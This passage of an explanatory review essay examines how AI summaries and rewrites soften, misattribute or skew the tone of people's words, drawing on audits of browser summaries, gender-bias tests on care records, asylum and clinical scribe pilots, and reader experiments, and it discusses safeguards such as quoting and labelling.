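A summary can also misrepresent a speaker by attributing someone else's words to her. In an average browser summary, 82.8% of sentences contained only facts that the article supported, 2.5% contradicted the article and 14.7% contained something that wasn't in it. An annotator examined 880 sentences and found wholly invented claims in nine, but attribution errors in 51, or about one in 17.

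These errors often happened when a browser merged two speakers' statements. In one article, a rights advocate expected around 200 immigration agents to begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, while local officials expected only that there would be sweeps in several cities. The summary attributed the details to both, which makes the officials seem better informed than they were, and perhaps more alarmed.

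Earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants answering questions about the news can distort their sources or misattribute information. The browsers may have done better because summarising an open page is easier than finding and combining several sources, as those assistants had to do. But GPT-5.5 scored the browsers' accuracy by checking whether the article supported the facts in each sentence, so a summary could put slightly milder words inside quotation marks, where readers are more likely to remember them, and still pass. Measuring such changes would require comparing every quotation in a summary with the article, word for word.

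### Care records that differ for men and women

News articles are public, so a reader who doubts a summary can check it against the original. This is much harder with a care record, which may also affect how much help someone gets.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. This wasn't an audit of a product, because he ran the models himself, but the records were real. He made a second version of each description with the person's gender changed and nothing else. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma showed many:

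| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Happy | 272 | 387 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |

A summary might describe a man as having a "complex medical history" but a woman with the same record as having just a "medical history", or as managing well "despite" her limitations. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

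Rickman measured tone by comparing men's summaries with women's, rather than comparing summaries with their sources. When Gemma described a man as "unable" to do something and a woman as requiring assistance, it may have softened her needs or exaggerated his. The missing diagnoses are easier to interpret, because Rickman searched for invented medical terms and found only 18 in all the summaries by the four models. The woman's summary had therefore almost certainly left out conditions that were in her record.

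The sentiment scores add little evidence. The two classifiers that Rickman kept both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but only by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1, and their scores barely correlated (0.09). He had to discard a third classifier because it scored the men's and women's versions of the original records differently, much as some emotion classifiers detect more anger in African American English (AAE).

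Gemma and Llama 3 are small models from 2024. LSE's statement about the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, says it's unclear which models councils use. The result is a good reason to test the models councils use, but it doesn't show how they behave.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In an asylum interview, the claimant's words are often the main evidence, and how certain she sounded can matter as much as what she said. Suppose she says, "I think they were police, it was dark," but the summary states that police arrested her. If she later tells a tribunal that she isn't sure who the men were, she may seem to have changed her story.

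The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the first pilot, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%.

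Specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 users who answered a survey, 23% (about six people) weren't fully confident in the remaining summaries. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about accurate summaries, but it doesn't show how the faulty 9% would have affected decisions, because no decision-maker saw them.

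The evaluation reports no measure of tone, hedging or emphasis. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, so a decision-maker who wanted to check how sure the claimant had sounded would have had to search for the passage.

In a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence*, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. That should catch many factual errors, but it may be less effective against a misleading impression. Pilot users said that the summary helped them orient themselves in a case, so they might then read the transcript with the summary's version in mind. None of the 11 users interviewed thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people often don't notice such an influence. In a campaign briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that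 the Home Office is now using the tool, which runs on GPT-4o, and argue that this could be unlawful.

### Notes by social workers and doctors

Social workers in many British councils now record their conversations and let software write the notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the think tank where Parker works, consulted 39 social workers with experience of these tools in 17 local authorities.

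*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that several social workers described the AI tools' notes as "very academic and very formal" and less centred on the person. This sounds like normalising, and it is some of the only evidence about tone from people who were present at the conversation and then read the output. But these are remarks by a few users, not a measurement, and social workers' own notes may be formal too. Many in the same group were enthusiastic about the tools, mostly because they saved time.

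In the best-known error from the study, a tool wrongly recorded that someone had expressed suicidal thoughts, and the social worker caught it. Parker points out that a persistent slant in how summaries describe men and women would be harder to spot than an outright mistake. A note that is slightly too formal or too calm would probably be even harder to spot, since no single sentence in it is wrong.

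*Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the recording within 30 days as standard. JUSTICE is concerned that a family court couldn't then establish whether a parent had said the words in the record. The court would also lose the only evidence of how the parent said them.

Public bodies usually judge these tools by the hours they save. A tool for probation officers in England and Wales could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to a National Audit Office case study described in Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*.

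Clinical studies go further and rate the notes themselves, but for qualities other than tone, register or dialect. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by AI for the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI did better on thoroughness and organisation, and slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). A note could get full marks on these qualities even if it recorded a patient's terror about a lump as "patient reports concern".

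*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a larger study, in which Morey and colleagues compared an AI tool with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. The tool's notes were about as good as the scribes' for adults but worse for children. This study also measured general quality, but the same design would work well for tone. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* comes closer to the subject by listing "misplaced emphasis" and statements that the patient later corrected among the faults that doctors should look for in AI notes. In *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues*, the doctors' organisation Medical Protection objects that the tools never receive these cues.

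### How the products compare with the laboratory

Summaries were usually calmer than their sources in both the browser audit and the laboratory tests. About 22% of the browser summaries had a different negativity label from their article, compared with 24% of the interview summaries by the four older models that Alessa and colleagues tested. In the browsers, nearly four times as many articles lost negativity as gained it, while the ratio for the interviews was only about 1.4 to 1. The labels and sources differ, so the higher ratio doesn't establish that products soften text more than bare models do. But the audit makes it unlikely that softening is caused only by researchers' prompts.

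The browsers' summaries were also much more likely to lose anger than fear, a difference that a single sentiment score would have hidden. One plausible reason is that fear often comes from the event and anger from the person describing it. A dry summary of a wildfire is still frightening, but a summary of a complaint keeps its anger only if the writer mentions it. If that's right, complaints should lose more than news does when summarised, because the speaker's anger is a larger part of their content.

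The closest evidence on records of people's own words still comes from laboratory studies. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) reports on open models' summaries of life-story interviews, which psychologists reviewed. The models underemphasised emotionally weighty events and altered men's emotional expression more than women's. This is compatible with Rickman's finding that Gemma understated women's needs, since a model could mute a man's feelings and still describe his illnesses in full. Together, the findings suggest that no simple rule, such as "women's summaries are softer", will hold for every kind of record.

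None of the studies of asylum, social-work or clinical tools described here scored how angry, frightened or certain a person sounded and then compared that with the record. A study under way at the University of Oxford could do so. Its researchers say groups of GPs and patients will review recordings of appointments and compare AI summaries with GPs' own notes. This provides the source, the output and a human baseline for the same conversation, so the researchers would only need to add a question asking the patients whether each note conveys how worried the person in the recording was.

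## What altered tone does to readers and speakers, and when softening is wanted

To learn whether altered tone matters, researchers have to measure what readers decide or feel after reading, and what speakers think of the words presented as theirs. A medical note that leaves out a patient's fear, for example, may do no harm if the next doctor to read it would have treated her the same way anyway.

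### Positive summaries of lukewarm reviews

Alessa and colleagues added a shopping experiment after a peer reviewer objected that they had never tested whether altered summaries affect people's decisions. Seventy people read either neutral and negative reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or the positive summaries a model had made of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. They would also have paid 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

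Alessa and colleagues say people were 32% more likely to buy, but the difference between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%.

The result is less certain than the statistics suggest. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two percentages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a value of 78. With these percentages, that implies about 660 answers, or nine to ten per person. The test treats every answer as independent, but a single shopper who tends to say yes could have given ten of the yeses. The gap would probably still be statistically significant under a stricter test. If the 70 people had given one answer each, half of them after a summary, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

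A bigger limitation is that, according to UC San Diego, the researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes. Only about 4% of review summaries from the four older models that Alessa and colleagues tested turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points and the other summaries changed nothing, the overall chance of a purchase would rise by a little over one point. About 11% of the summaries turned a positive review neutral or negative, so sales could fall overall.

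The experiment also had no group that read faithful summaries. A summary has less room than a review for annoying details, so even one that gets the overall verdict right might make people more willing to buy. The more positive tone probably caused much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

### Criticism moves readers more than praise

A larger shopping experiment compared positive and negative summaries directly. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied tweets, asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. For each product, people read the description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. They rated the product from 1 to 5 after each step.

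The researchers made the summaries by editing Amazon's own, so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features. In one version customers praise the camera's smooth menu system, and in the other they call it clunky. These are the average shifts in people's attitude toward the product, in the direction of the summary, calculated from the study's regression for someone whose earlier rating was average:

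| When people read the summary | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.48 points | 0.30 points |
| After the reviews | 0.62 points | 0.16 points |

Part of the difference may come from the rating scale. If the product description had already led people to choose 4 or 5, a positive summary had little room to raise the rating. The regression adjusts for earlier ratings, but only roughly. Other research that Wang and colleagues cite also found that negative reviews affect sales more than positive ones, so the direction of the difference is believable even if the exact ratio isn't.

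If criticism moves readers this much more than praise, softening a complaint probably changes more decisions than toning down a compliment by the same amount. But both shopping experiments used summaries that changed the verdict, so neither measured the more common kind of softening, in which "furious" becomes "annoyed" and the verdict stays the same.

### Emotional and neutral news

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, varied tone while keeping the story the same. At the University of Delaware, they used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite an article about local emergency managers who no longer count on FEMA, the US disaster agency. The rewrites used either neutral or emotionally extreme language, and presented either several points of view or only one. A total of 180 people each read one rewrite, without knowing that a model had produced it, and another 45 read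 the original. Their average ratings were:

| Version | Anger (1–5) | Disgust (1–5) | Anxiety (1–5) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.93 | 2.62 | 2.84 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, several views | 3.02 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one view | 3.24 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 5.20 |
| Extreme, several views | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 5.44 |
| Extreme, one view | 3.18 | 3.36 | 3.53 | 5.42 |

Readers of either extreme version felt more disgust than readers of the original, and those who read the extreme version that presented one view also felt more anxiety. The differences in anger could be due to chance. Readers trusted the extreme versions about as much as the original.

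Readers reported slightly more anger, disgust and anxiety after the neutral versions than after the original, though these differences too could be chance. The original may have been fairly calm already, leaving little emotion to remove. The experiment is decent evidence that dramatising news affects readers, but it doesn't support the idea that softening it makes them feel better.

The ratings may also be unreliable. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments because they were copied, off-topic, apparently AI-generated or otherwise useless, but kept those people's ratings. Readers of the original rated their happiness at 3.47, well above their anxiety, which is odd for an article about looming disasters. Careless answers tend to hide differences between versions, so the real effects on trust could be larger than those in the table.

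Shoppers seem to like having emotion in a summary. In *Bridging Cognition and Affect*, Attri and Attri (2026) trained a small model to include customers' feelings, and the reasons for them, in summaries of product reviews. In their user study, 82% of readers preferred these summaries. They take this as confirmation that emotion helps people decide what to buy, but preferring a summary doesn't show that it leads to better decisions. Readers might also prefer a summary that exaggerates customers' feelings, because it is livelier. Still, the result weakens the argument that summaries have to be bland because readers want them that way.

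### Writers who lose their voice and don't mind

People who write with a model are both the speakers and the first readers of its output. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it.

Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly, for example to look things up or get advice, and reported generating less than 40% of their text with it. The other 27, the heavy users, rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs. They were about as satisfied with the result, and they didn't report struggling any less with the writing.

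The share of neutral essays was also 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the people writing alone had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users would have been.

The researchers assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more likely both to let the model write the essay and to end up neutral, even if the model changed nobody's position. The heavy users are also a self-selected group, while the 45 people who wrote alone include some who would have used the model heavily if they'd had it.

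The light users' voice ratings were similar to those of people who wrote alone, which suggests that the model did make heavy users' essays feel less in their own voice. Because access was random, the people with access to the model and the people who wrote alone should have been about the same mix. If the heavy users were simply people who never feel that an essay is in their own voice, the remaining light users should have given higher ratings than the people who wrote alone. The groups were small, so this check is rough.

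The same check would work for the neutral essays. If selection explained the whole increase, light users should have written neutral essays less often than people who wrote alone. A simpler analysis would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't, which would preserve the random assignment. If heavy use caused the 68.9% increase and light use had no effect, the increase across all 55 would be about half that, or 34%.

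Given the satisfaction result, a company that asks users only whether they are happy with a rewrite could get excellent ratings for a writing tool that makes everybody sound alike. To find out, it would have to ask separately whether the text still sounds like the user.

### Suggested replies and the people who receive them

Changed wording can also affect how two people see each other. Before chatbots became common, email and messaging apps offered short ready-made replies, such as "Sounds good!" In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (2021), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of strangers discuss a policy question by text, and randomly varied who could use these replies.

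The suggestions made conversations faster and their language more positive. People felt closer to partners who used them and rated those partners as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using the suggestions rated that partner more negatively. The researchers didn't control who became suspicious, so some people may have suspected a machine because their partner already seemed cold.

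Current models raise the same problem on a larger scale because they can write the whole message. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed about 1,100 professionals for *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025). They found that 83% considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used only a little AI help, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. The respondents were reacting to messages that the researchers supplied, and an employee who has worked with someone for years may be more forgiving.

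A message made more cheerful may therefore improve a relationship only while the recipient believes the sender wrote it. If the tenant's landlord realises that software wrote "Thanks so much!", he may doubt her sincerity in the rest of the message, including the parts she wrote herself.

### When softening helps

The best evidence for softening comes from political arguments. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, paired up more than 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3 occasionally offered one person alternative versions of a message before it went out. A version might restate the partner's point, acknowledge the partner's view or just be more polite. The person could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original, and people accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

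The partners of people who received this help rated the conversations more highly and became more willing to accept that the other side had a right to its opinion. The suggestions improved the tone without systematically shifting participants' views on guns. Besides removing hostility, some suggestions added signs of listening that the writer hadn't included. If the writer wasn't listening, this misrepresents her, but she saw the words and chose to send them.

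A later project applied a similar idea to groups. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a model write statements summing up the views of small groups in Britain, then revise them after participants criticised the drafts. In one of the few comparisons with a human baseline, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

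Readers may also ask for softer language to protect themselves. Khatiwada and colleagues asked people to imagine they had switched on a feature that made distressing news less upsetting without changing the facts. About 29% were entirely comfortable relying on it, 34% wanted clear labels, 25% wanted a person to oversee it, and 9% were not comfortable at all. One participant said, "I want to know the tone was adjusted, not the truth."

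SoftBank's voice-calming software is meant to protect call-centre staff. They have a stronger claim to softening than people reading the news, because they can't leave when a customer abuses them, the way a reader can close a page.

Speakers sometimes want their tone or dialect changed. The tenant may be afraid of her landlord, or may know from experience that he ignores angry messages. Some Black Americans want help writing in SAE for work. An assistant that always preserved anger and dialect would be useless to them. If they asked for the change, a low tone-fidelity score would be a sign that the rewrite had succeeded.

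### What gets lost when complaints arrive calm

A reader can tell from a person's anger or distress how serious a problem is and what may happen next. A clerk who reads the tenant's original message can infer that she has run out of patience and that a polite holding reply won't be enough. Softening the message removes this information before it reaches the clerk, the one person who could act on it.

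The loss of tone can also mislead readers about a whole group. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of polarised social media threads led people to see the threads as balanced. A council that reads a summary of residents' comments on a new road could similarly conclude, wrongly, that opinion is mild and evenly split. In the browser audit, anger disappeared from summaries far more often than fear did, which makes this more plausible.

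Softening could also push a complaint down the queue if it affects some complaints more than others. Suppose an office rates urgency from 0 to 10, and the tenant's message deserves a 9 while her neighbour's deserves a 7. If the office's software softens both messages and halves their scores, she still comes first, with 4.5 against 3.5. If only the tenant's phone softens messages, and hers is rated 6, the neighbour gets his repair first.

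Even equal softening can put more complaints in the wrong order if the ratings are noisy. Suppose each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. When the true scores are two points apart, the office puts the two complaints in the wrong order about 8% of the time. When softening has shrunk the gap to one point, that rises to about 24%. None of the experiments here followed softened complaints through a real queue, so how often this happens is unknown.

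The tenant also can't correct a change she doesn't know about. She can read her own phone's rewrite before she sends it, but she may never see a summary made by the office's software. She will then probably blame the clerk for his indifference, and the clerk may think she didn't complain very strongly.

The evidence for softening comes mostly from situations unlike complaints. In the gun conversations, the speaker approved the words, both people had equal standing, and the purpose was to keep talking. People usually complain to someone with more power, to get something done. So it's reasonable to favour tools that offer to soften a speaker's message and still oppose software that softens complaints on arrival.

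Protecting staff from angry callers is the hardest case, because the harm to staff is real and the caller won't agree to sound calmer. The clerk needs to know that a caller is angry but doesn't need to hear the shouting. Software could make the voice quieter and less harsh while showing "very angry, threatens to call the city" on the clerk's screen. For this to work, the software would have to recognise anger correctly, and emotion classifiers often fail to do so, especially for African American English (AAE).

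### Asking, labelling, showing and quoting

*Asking the speaker* is the most direct safeguard, and the gun conversations show that people will use it. A general question such as "Are you happy with this version?" probably won't be enough, since the heavy users in the essay trial were satisfied with text they felt wasn't in their voice. Pointing out the specific change would be better, such as telling the tenant that the new version omits her threat to call the city. This adds a step for the speaker, and an office can't easily do it for a voicemail or an old interview.

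*Disclosing the change* has an unclear effect on readers. After the first ratings in the Delaware experiment, Khatiwada and colleagues told people that a model had rewritten the article, showed them the original and asked them to rate the rewrite again. Average trust fell by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The researchers write in their abstract that disclosure modestly improved trust, but trust rose only for the neutral version with several views, from 5.27 to 5.49, and fell for the other three. The overall drop was statistically significant in one of their tests, but another showed no reliable effect of disclosure.

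People learned about the model and saw the original at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the comparison. People may have trusted an extreme version less because they could see how the model had changed the original. A fair test would give some readers only the label and others only the original.

A more basic problem with labels is that a clerk who reads that AI "may have adjusted the tone" of a message still doesn't know whether the tenant was calm or furious. He may also hold the label against her, as people did when they suspected their partners of using suggested replies. A label such as "Software softened this message; the original was very angry" is more useful because it restores some of the missing information. Khatiwada and colleagues recommend labels that describe what changed and who checked it, and a switch between the original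 and neutral versions, but they tested neither.

*Keeping the original beside the output* has better support. When the summary and the reviews in the shopping experiment disagreed, reading the reviews changed people's attitudes in 78% of cases, and reading the summary did so in 54%. The reviews also moved people about 0.7 points further, and had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. The summaries had much less influence when people read them second. This suggests that readers can still correct a wrong impression from a summary by reading the original.

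But she does have to read it. Wang and colleagues showed every participant both texts, and they cite other research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it. Their participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more, and people who underestimate a summary's influence have little reason to check it.

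A softened summary may also be harder to correct than the reversed summaries in that experiment. A glowing summary obviously contradicts the four furious reviews below it, but "Tenant would like the heater repaired" is consistent with the tenant's message. A clerk might skim the original, see the same facts and keep his first impression. When the summary and the reviews agreed, 43% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the reviews. For short messages like the tenant's, which takes about ten seconds to read, the simplest solution is to put the original first or leave out the summary.

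*Quoting key phrases* suits longer sources, such as interviews and hour-long calls, which few people will read or hear in full. A ticket could read: "No heat nine days, baby in flat. Wants repair today 'or I'm calling the city'." This keeps the threat in the tenant's own words and adds very little length. A program can also check that every quoted phrase appears exactly in the source, which is far easier than judging whether a paraphrase has the right tone. The check matters because readers tend to remember quoted words as the speaker's own.

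Models may need explicit instructions to do this. In the Delaware rewrites, neutral versions tended to use fewer direct quotations, while extreme versions often kept or strengthened them, although the prompts didn't mention quotations. Khatiwada and colleagues cite experiments in which quotations from named people made news stories more emotional for readers. A model asked for neutral language may therefore remove the speakers' own words along with the writer's adjectives.

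Even a verbatim quotation can mislead, depending on which words are chosen. If a summary of a calm forty-minute call quoted only the one sentence where the tenant swore, she would sound abusive. It is better to quote the words that change what the reader should do, which in her case are the deadline and the threat.
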